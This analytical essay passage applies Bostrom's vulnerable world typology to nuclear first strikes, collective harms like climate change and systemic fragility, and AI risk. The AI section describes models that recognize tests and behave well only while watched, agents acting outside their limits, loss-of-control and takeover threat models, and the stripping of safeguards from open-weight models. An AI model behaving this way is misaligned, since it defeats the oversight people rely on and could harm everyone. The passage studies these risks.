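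According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief from *International Security*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent, because missile guidance and knowledge of the submarine's own position had improved.

If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attack with two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and about two in 2017. This is the best case for the attacker, because the assumption of independence is doubtful. Leitenberg (2026), writing on American counterforce capabilities, lists unreliable missiles, errors in aiming and "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next, among the constraints on such an attack. If a flaw in the guidance system made every missile miss in the same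 direction, a second warhead would hardly help. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attacker's arrived.

Even two surviving silos might be enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who think that even a vulnerable nuclear arsenal is a strong deterrent, because a small probability of retaliation is frightening enough. The decision rule helps show when they are right. Suppose that a state would lose two cities if it struck first and a hundred if it were struck. It then has reason to strike first only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 2 per cent. In peacetime, when nobody expects an attack, the prospect of losing two cities is an excellent reason not to start a war. In a severe crisis, a leader might easily put the chance of an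 attack above 2 per cent. Small, vulnerable arsenals can therefore deter unprovoked attacks and still be dangerous in a crisis.

Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to assess. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. They include artificial intelligence and anti-submarine warfare among the technologies that make the improvements in accuracy and sensing more dangerous. Bostrom cites their work for the view that such advances threaten deterrence, especially for states with small, unsophisticated arsenals.

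The attacker's task is still very demanding, because missing one submarine may mean losing many cities. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines at sea, its chance of sinking all ten would be only 35 per cent. Against a country with a single submarine on patrol, as Britain often has, an attacker with the same technology would succeed nine times out of ten. This supports Lieber and Press's conclusion that the most powerful countries should be able to keep a survivable force while weaker ones struggle to.

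A navy that learned to track enemy submarines would want to keep this secret, so outsiders might not hear of the breakthrough until long afterward. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet fleet at very short notice. The submarines that were supposed to make a first strike impossible may therefore have been vulnerable for a time. The United States did not attack, but the Soviet Union also had missiles in silos, so a first strike would still have been far from safe.

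Missile defence may also weaken a second strike. A system that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. In 2025 the United States announced plans for Golden Dome, a national defence system that would include interceptors in space. Russia and China objected that it would be destabilizing. Even if the system worked poorly, a rival that feared it might build more missiles or prepare to fire them sooner.

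China is already building more nuclear warheads. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected its deployed arsenal to double from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years, and reported a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A state that doubted its arsenal would survive an attack would build more warheads, but so might a state that wanted prestige or more power to threaten others.

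Lewis-Jones reports that Chinese strategists worry that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten their nuclear forces. In an ordinary war, an attack on radar stations or communications used for conventional fighting might also blind the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the victim might take it for the start of a disarming strike. In one American wargame about a conflict over Taiwan, 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Such games can show how a disaster might happen, but not how likely it is. Lewis-Jones also notes that the choice in this game was between a bad settlement, defeat and nuclear weapons, so leaders might use nuclear weapons to avoid losing even if they did not believe a first strike was safe.

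Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They argue that better weapons could deter wars and limit the damage if deterrence failed, but accept that these weapons could also provoke arms races and dangerous ways of deploying them. Ellsberg's analysis gives another reason for caution, because a rival that the United States could disarm more easily would have more to lose by waiting. Its critical risk, the probability of attack above which it would strike first, would fall. Better weapons might therefore make war more likely while reducing the damage to the United States if one occurred.

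The theory gives more support to their warning against cuts. Schelling observed that concern about surprise attack can be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles rather than fewer. If half of a country's missiles would survive a first strike, a country with 200 would have 100 left to retaliate with, while a country with 20 would have only 10. Very low limits on both sides could therefore make a first strike more tempting.

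The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and China was never a party. The treaty also provided for inspections and data exchanges, which helped each side know what the other was doing. Losing these sources of information may increase the risk of a first strike more than losing the warhead limit, because leaders who know less about a rival's forces can more easily suspect the worst.

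## How can many small harms add up to devastation?

In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can devastate civilization, but very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. They can be ordinary people who want to save money or time. Global warming works this way, but Bostrom has to imagine a worse version to reach that scale.

### Worse global warming

Each person's contribution to actual global warming is tiny. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels come to about 200 billion tonnes and add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), an article on the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment. If eight billion people shared those emissions equally, each would add about 2.5 trillionths of a degree a year.

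Bostrom first imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, where emissions that would cause 3°C of warming in our world cause 15 or 20°C. Fossil fuels could also be more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and harder to develop. The gases might build up for years with little visible harm before temperatures rose sharply. He adds that, for the result to be devastating, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) may also have to be infeasible, since people could otherwise use it to avoid the worst effects.

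These changes make the problem worse in different ways. Cheap fuel gives people more reason to emit, and a delay leaves them without warning. A more sensitive climate multiplies the damage but barely changes anyone's private choice. If the climate were six times as sensitive, a person would add 15 trillionths of a degree a year, which is still too little to give them a selfish reason to drive less.

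Bostrom notes that complex life might never have evolved if the climate were as sensitive as in his example. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, the air held some 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 410 when he was writing. That is more than three doublings, so at 15°C per doubling the Cambrian would have been almost 50°C hotter than today. This calculation is crude, because the Sun was a few per cent dimmer then, which would have offset much of the warming. But a climate that sensitive would probably also have reacted strongly to volcanoes and changes in the Sun, so his doubt is reasonable.

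Bostrom therefore suggests a substance that barely occurs in nature, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, kilogram for kilogram. He imagines that industry had found uses for them on a far greater scale, and that their effects on the climate were dramatic but delayed. The long survival of life on Earth is no evidence that such a gas would be safe, because life had never been exposed to it.

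### Why one person has so little reason to stop

Bostrom also considers a general case in which almost everyone can take some action that saves them a fraction X of a year's income, and civilization is devastated if half the world's people take it. If X is zero, few people will take the action, but more will as X grows.

Let X be 1 per cent, and suppose that eight billion people have equal incomes. Devastation costs each of them five years' income, which is what they would lose if world output halved for ten years. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the number of people who act. Then:

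- The total loss is 8 billion × 5, or 40 billion years' income.
- Four billion people cause it, so each act does harm worth 10 years' income.
- The person who acts bears one eight-billionth of that harm, or about a billionth of a year's income.

The person gains a hundredth of a year's income by acting, which is about eight million times their own share of the harm. But the total harm is a thousand times the gain. If half the world acts, even the people who acted end up far worse off than if nobody had.

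On these numbers, people would hold back if they cared about a stranger's loss even a thousandth as much as their own. Bostrom still thinks a gain of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, because most people donate so little to global charity. He admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, in which case charitable giving is a poor guide to their restraint. Restraint may also be less worthwhile if harm is not proportional to the number of people who act. If nothing happened until half the world had acted, and then everything collapsed at once, almost any single act would make no difference.

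Making people more altruistic would help less than one might expect. Suppose a dramatic moral improvement doubled the gain needed to tempt people into causing harm, from 1 to 2 per cent of income. It would prevent devastation only where the gain from the harmful act lay between those two figures, because people already resist smaller gains and would still give in to larger ones. If the gain could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with each doubling equally likely, the improvement would prevent only about 15 per cent of the disasters.

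Altruism might do more good through politics. A voter who would not give up 1 per cent of a year's income when acting alone has a strong selfish reason to support a law requiring everyone to do so, because the law would save that voter five years' income. Bostrom suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift to a more cooperative state that would support stronger governance.

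The law might not have to be worldwide. A country of 80 million people has 1 per cent of the world's population, so it bears 1 per cent of the harm its citizens cause. Each act costs the country a tenth of a year's income and saves the person who does it a hundredth of a year's income. The country would therefore benefit from a ban even if no other country had one, as would any country with more than eight million people. But if the act saved 20 per cent of a year's income, only countries with more than 160 million people would gain by acting alone. Type-2b vulnerabilities are therefore hardest to deal with when the private gain is large, or when the harm is so distant or uncertain that governments discount it.

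### Why did the ozone treaty work?

CFCs caused a real problem of this kind by drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which they later strengthened into a full phase-out. Every UN member state has joined it, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of this century. Bostrom counts the treaty as a success, but says the world's record on global warming does not inspire confidence that it could solve harder problems quickly.

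That record is mixed. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Their growth slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times. UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to the Mail & Guardian.

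According to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 assessments. It did not improve in 2026, and projected warming under pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. One of the UNEP assessment's co-authors attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

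In 2019 Bostrom wrote that efforts to curb emissions had achieved little globally. This now looks somewhat too gloomy. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and notes that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But emissions are still growing, though more slowly, whereas the Montreal Protocol nearly eliminated CFCs.

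The biggest difference was probably the cost of stopping. Manufacturers used CFCs in a fairly small range of products, and chemical companies developed substitutes. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In Bostrom's terms, X was tiny for CFCs and is much larger for fossil fuels. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, as one would expect if a large country had reason to act alone.

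It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs, so governments could restrict production without supervising everyone who owned a refrigerator. Fossil fuels come from many more producers, often in countries that depend on the income. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no comparable penalty. The United States left, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV.

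The harm from CFCs was also easier to see than the harm from climate change. Measurements showed a hole in the ozone layer, and people in rich countries feared skin cancer. Climate damage builds up over decades and falls heavily on poorer countries, which have done less to cause it.

Two cases are too few to show how much each feature mattered, and the features are connected. Cheap substitutes made companies less hostile to the treaty and made it easier for governments to threaten trade restrictions. If cost was decisive, cheap solar and wind power may eventually replace coal as the substitutes replaced CFCs. Bostrom's imaginary gas is more worrying than the real CFCs because industries would depend on it heavily and nobody would see the harm until late.

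### The runaway mob

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and so grows bigger and more powerful. He cites a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak for the idea. The scenario is an extreme example of a bad social equilibrium, in which each person does the best they can given what everyone else is doing, but all would be better off if everyone behaved differently.

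A person's reason to join the mob depends on its size, whereas a driver saves money by burning petrol whatever other people do. Suppose that joining is as bad as a 10 per cent chance of being killed, and that a person's chance of meeting the mob equals the mob's share of the population. People do better to refuse while that share is below 10 per cent and to join once it is above, and each person who joins gives everyone else more reason to join.

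The police could break up a small mob fairly easily but might be powerless against a large one. Bostrom thinks that stabilizing some Type-2b vulnerabilities could therefore require much more surveillance and social control. His "worse global warming" scenario wouldn't, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few go unpunished.

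Bostrom worries that inventions could make equilibria like mob rule easier to start or harder to escape, though few people would expect a literal mob to take over the world. The cryptographic incentive system for criminals that he imagines would be one such invention, and many states already struggle to control organized crime.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that civilization could collapse even if nobody drew a black ball. He compares civilization to a robot that explores a landscape for rewards and digs until the ground gives way. As useful inventions accumulate, people come to depend on all of them working together. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

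He begins with a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with 10 parts has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance. Manheim illustrates this with farming. A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialized computer chips and distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left or what to order.

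Spare parts can solve most of this problem if failures are independent. If each of the 100 parts has a backup that also fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of the system failing drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a backup is little use if the same event disables both it and the original part. Manheim's argument therefore depends heavily on shared causes of failure. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, car manufacturers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigments from one factory, which had shut down. A set of security flaws called Spectre affected many computer processors because their designers had used the same technique to make them faster.

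Companies have some reason to protect themselves, but not enough. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would bankrupt it and do another $1 billion of damage to others. Removing the risk would be worth up to $1 million to its owners but $11 million to society. Manheim therefore calls resilience a public good and compares fragility to pollution. He adds that moderate spending on safety may make matters worse in the long run. If failures become rarer, people get fewer warnings, build more on top of the weak system, and lose the older equipment and skills they could have gone back to.

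Manheim accepts that his hypothesis of rising fragility holds only if three conditions are met. New technology must continue to favour efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that everyone can afford plenty of spare capacity. Weak points must remain hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because engineers designed them to survive failures, though Manheim replies that such designs protect only against the faults engineers expect.

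There is little evidence yet that the trend leads to collapse. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, and the pigment shortage was nowhere near a catastrophe. People also improvise, as when a car manufacturer sells cars in other colours, so systems rarely need every part as strictly as the formula assumes. The word "indefinitely" leaves the hypothesis without a time limit, a weakness it shares with Bostrom's definition. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* connects the idea with a "global polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled. A weaker version on the EA Forum is easier to defend. It claims only that collapse could matter as much as extinction, because people might find it very hard to rebuild their technology, and not that collapse is inevitable.

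Manheim describes fragility as a "fifth possibility" beyond Bostrom's four types, but also as a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. His 2018 draft was titled *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*. Both descriptions have some merit. When companies cut inventories and share suppliers to save money, knowing that this makes a general breakdown slightly more likely, they fit the definition of Type-2b. If many firms and governments each gave AI systems a little more control, humans could gradually lose influence in the same way.

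But some fragility is dangerous because nobody knows about it. Even a perfectly coordinated world would build a system whose weakness no one had noticed, so this part of the problem is not a coordination failure. It is closer to Type-0, but Bostrom defines Type-0 as a hidden risk in "some technology", whereas here the risk comes from the way many harmless technologies fit together. His four types do not quite cover this case, although his formal hypothesis does, because it refers to "a set of capabilities".

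Known dangers and unknown weaknesses call for different remedies. Regulation could make companies pay for backups against known dangers, much as a tax could make people pay for pollution. Unknown weaknesses call for a variety of designs. Manheim points out that several species in an ecosystem often do the same job in different ways, so the system can survive losing one, while engineers usually choose a single efficient design and copy it. Using several designs costs more, but it can protect people against a failure that no one predicted.

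## Where does artificial intelligence fit in the typology?

Artificial intelligence could devastate civilization in several ways that fall under different types. Careful developers might launch a dangerous system by mistake, or a terrorist might use a chatbot to plan an attack. Rival companies might cut corners to finish first, or people might gradually hand control of society to machines through millions of separate decisions. A remedy for one of these may not address another. For example, checking customers' identities could keep a terrorist away from a model but would not slow a race between companies.

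The worst scenarios mostly involve systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A superintelligence would far surpass people. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### When careful developers are wrong

Suppose a company tests a new AI system thoroughly, independent experts agree that it is safe, and after launch it turns out to be misaligned and devastates civilization. If nobody intended harm or was rushing to beat a rival, this would be a Type-0 vulnerability.

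Tests can leave a lot of risk undetected. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a developer who does not know how dangerous a system is. The system's chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and it fails each test with a probability equal to that chance. A system with a 20 per cent risk therefore passes four tests out of five on average. The average risk is 50 per cent before any test, about 20 per cent after one pass, and about 9 per cent after three passes in a row, assuming no safety work between tests. Bostrom chose these numbers for illustration, and real tests may be better or worse.

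AI may also be harder to test than a bomb. Nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not physicists are studying it, but an AI system that could recognize a test might behave well during the test and badly after launch.

AI developers warn of the general danger, so it is hardly hidden. As with mirror life, a warned and well-coordinated world might decide not to build dangerous systems. But people who know that such systems can be dangerous might still mistake a particular one for safe, and its risk would then be hidden, as Type-0 requires. Bostrom adds that one developer's caution helps only if less careful developers do not then build the same technology.

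Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough capability, access and authority to escape human control if something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state unless people manage that pressure well. In that state, an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the alignment problem.

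They distinguish three degrees of lost control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort and expense, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Only strict loss of control is certain to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. In 2026 the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their intended limits. These incidents came nowhere near devastation, but they show that developers cannot yet rely on agents to stay within such limits.

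Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point. This claim is weaker than the vulnerable world hypothesis because they give no probability or date, and a threat need not end in catastrophe. They propose keeping the vulnerability in "perennial suspension", which Bostrom would call stabilization, by monitoring AI systems and giving them no more access than each task needs.

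### Does AI help individuals cause mass harm?

An AI model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability. Models now do very well on written biology tests, but growing a virus also takes practical skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a virus of the kind used in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were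 switched off.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with LLMs did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without, which narrowly missed significance. The group with LLMs also got further through most procedures.

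After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only nine people completed the central tasks and the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Sotos's formula suggests that a modest effect might matter. In his example with 3,000 capable people, having 1.4 times as many would cut the median time before mass destruction from 231 years to 165. This only shows how the risk changes with the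 number of capable people, because the trial did not measure anyone's ability to cause mass destruction.

The result is hard to apply to a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might struggle to obtain, but only eight weeks and nobody to help them. The models have also improved since, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Safeguards on a company's own website matter less once similar models are freely available. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in 2025 that the average lag was about three months. A gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi reported that its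 leading open-weight model scored 46.3 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the best closed model.

When a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, governments and companies have some time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Three months would be enough to warn laboratories, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Published weights, like a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, cannot be taken back, because people will have copied them.

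### The race to launch first

Bostrom classes one AI danger as Type-2a. In a note to his 2019 article, he describes a race to develop machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The harm is a risk externality, as in the imagined race with Germany.

Bostrom cites a model of a race to build powerful AI that he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins and launches the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe. A team that chooses 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

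Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0 a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Abilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting safety. With n teams, the safety level depends on what they know:

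- If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses μ/(n × e), or 1 if that is lower.
- If each team knows only its own ability c, it chooses c/(1 + (n − 1) × e), again up to 1.
- If everyone knows every team's ability, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1.

When μ is 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
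|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. But when each team knows only its own ability and enmity is very low, adding a third team reduces the risk slightly, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions.

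Surprisingly, information can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and its stronger rivals cut theirs to stay ahead. Teams are more willing to be careful when they don't know anyone's ability, including their own. Knowing everyone's ability can be less dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a team that knows it is far ahead has less reason to cut safety. But when skill matters much more, knowing everyone's ability is the more dangerous of the two. With μ at 4 and two fully hostile teams, the risk is 0 if they know nothing, 8 per cent if each knows only its own ability and 23 per cent if each knows both.

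The model leaves out a lot. Real developers can change their minds during a race, governments can stop them, and some safety work makes a product better. Developers may also underestimate the danger and so take more risk than the model predicts. Its most useful lesson is that teams which fully understand the danger, and would lose everything in a disaster, may still take large risks to avoid losing to a rival.

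Small leads are particularly dangerous. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival and both know it, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Bostrom writes that it is currently unclear which AI developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

One remedy is to make losing the race less painful. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In one version, a rival country could own up to 20 per cent of the leading company, with votes and a share of the profits. In the race model, this corresponds to lower enmity (e). If two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

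Shares might not reassure a government whose main fear is military defeat. Bostrom accepts that current foreign investment is certainly not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, and that the American government might still refuse to sell those rivals the best systems. He compares his proposal with an American national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, which he argues would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people from ownership. But investors' influence would be very unequal under his proposal, since it would depend on how many shares they could afford.

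Bostrom also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI improved very fast, so he suggests regular meetings between company leaders and a government task force, or placing officials inside the company. He describes the proposal as "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate the others, and that losing control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project before it succeeded.

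*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state could spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with its training of new models, and then openly attack its power supply or data centres. If each state expected this response to an attempt to race ahead, none would try. The paper argues that this already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers. It recommends that states make the threat clearer and safer, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

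Critics, including analysts at the research organization RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. Unlike a missile launch, progress towards superintelligence is gradual and may depend on software that is hard for spies to see, so governments would disagree about when a project had gone too far. A state could spread its computing over many sites or bury it underground, and sabotage might only delay the project. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

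The Stuxnet computer attack, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, gives both sides some support. It delayed Iran's programme without causing a war, so states can sometimes tolerate sabotage. But Iran continued to enrich uranium, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation because a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, often on ambiguous evidence, whereas a nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks. This brings back the problem of the safe first strike, where a false alarm may be enough to cause an attack. Governments would also need to know a lot about each other's progress, and in the race model that knowledge can lead teams to take fewer safety precautions. Inspections could help with both problems, though rivals that could agree on thorough inspections might also be able to agree to slow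 down.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026 leading developers began to say publicly that they should slow down. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. An Anthropic researcher resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill everyone.

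OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks during the summer, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses count somewhat against the race model, since a company gave up speed while its competitors continued. But they came after alarming incidents, so they do not show that a company would stop because of a theoretical risk alone. President Trump said the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

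Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use part of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, but with leads of only a few months, it cannot last long. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he fears that it might drive the work underground, move it to the military, become permanent, or require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. If hardware kept improving during a long pause, dangerous models might eventually run on ordinary computers, so a remedy for a Type-2a vulnerability could help create a Type-1 vulnerability.

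His general view in that paper is that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before using it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to progress fastest just after researchers have the actual system to study. Moving slowly also means that more people die of disease and old age that a superintelligence might cure.

He starts with a simple comparison. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

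(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Waiting can be better still if safety improves in the meantime. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Average life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent, so people should wait about nine years to launch a system with an initial risk of 50 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every year, the wait is about four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, waiting helps so little that they should launch at once. The figures differ in Bostrom's more detailed models, but a modest delay is usually still best.

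The argument depends on a narrow standard that counts only the interests of people already alive, so human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom has since said he would not endorse this standard all things considered. Someone who cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because a delay of a few decades would matter little to them compared with extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

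### Handing over control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. A business needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

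Each step could look sensible. A company that replaced its managers with better AI systems would make more money, and a company that refused might go bankrupt. A government might let AI systems draft laws because they worked faster than officials. These changes would reinforce each other, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer needed workers' taxes. In the end people might be unable to regain control, even if no AI system had ever rebelled.

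The incentives closely match those of a Type-2b vulnerability, since many actors each do slight damage for their own benefit. Whether the result counts as devastation is less clear. World output might keep rising and nobody might die, so the result could fail to meet either of Bostrom's numerical tests. But he defines devastation as an event "at least as bad" as those tests describe, and many people would think the permanent loss of human control worse than a long economic depression. Others might welcome losing control if the machines treated them well. The definition therefore leaves this case open to judgement, unlike a nuclear war.

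Bostrom raises a more violent possibility in a note and classes it as a special case of Type-2a. Today a ruler who killed a large part of the population would usually provoke a revolt and ruin the economy. An AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace workers, might remove both restraints. Several governments acting this way might together kill 15 per cent of the world's people.

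Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that rulers would commit mass killing. A ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and an automated economy could support the whole population comfortably with a small share of its income. Mass killing would therefore bring the ruler little benefit. But people would still depend on the ruler's goodwill, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about that kind of dependence.

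### When the AI system is the actor

Bostrom's types depend on what people want and what they have reason to do, and none of them describes the motives of a machine.

A misaligned system that deliberately attacked humanity could still fit the typology. The vulnerability would be Type-0 if careful, coordinated developers had launched the system by mistake, and Type-2a if a race had led developers to launch it. This classification helps identify what people should have done differently beforehand. It is less useful afterwards, because the system can possibly copy itself and, unlike strange matter, can plan and adapt.

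A related difficulty is that the semi-anarchic default condition includes a large population of actors with a "recognizably human" range of motives. If AI agents with motives very unlike ours came to make most of the important decisions, the world would no longer have that feature. On a literal reading, it would have left the default condition, but that alone would not make it safer. Bostrom allows for a world that becomes more orderly, but says little about one whose actors have changed.

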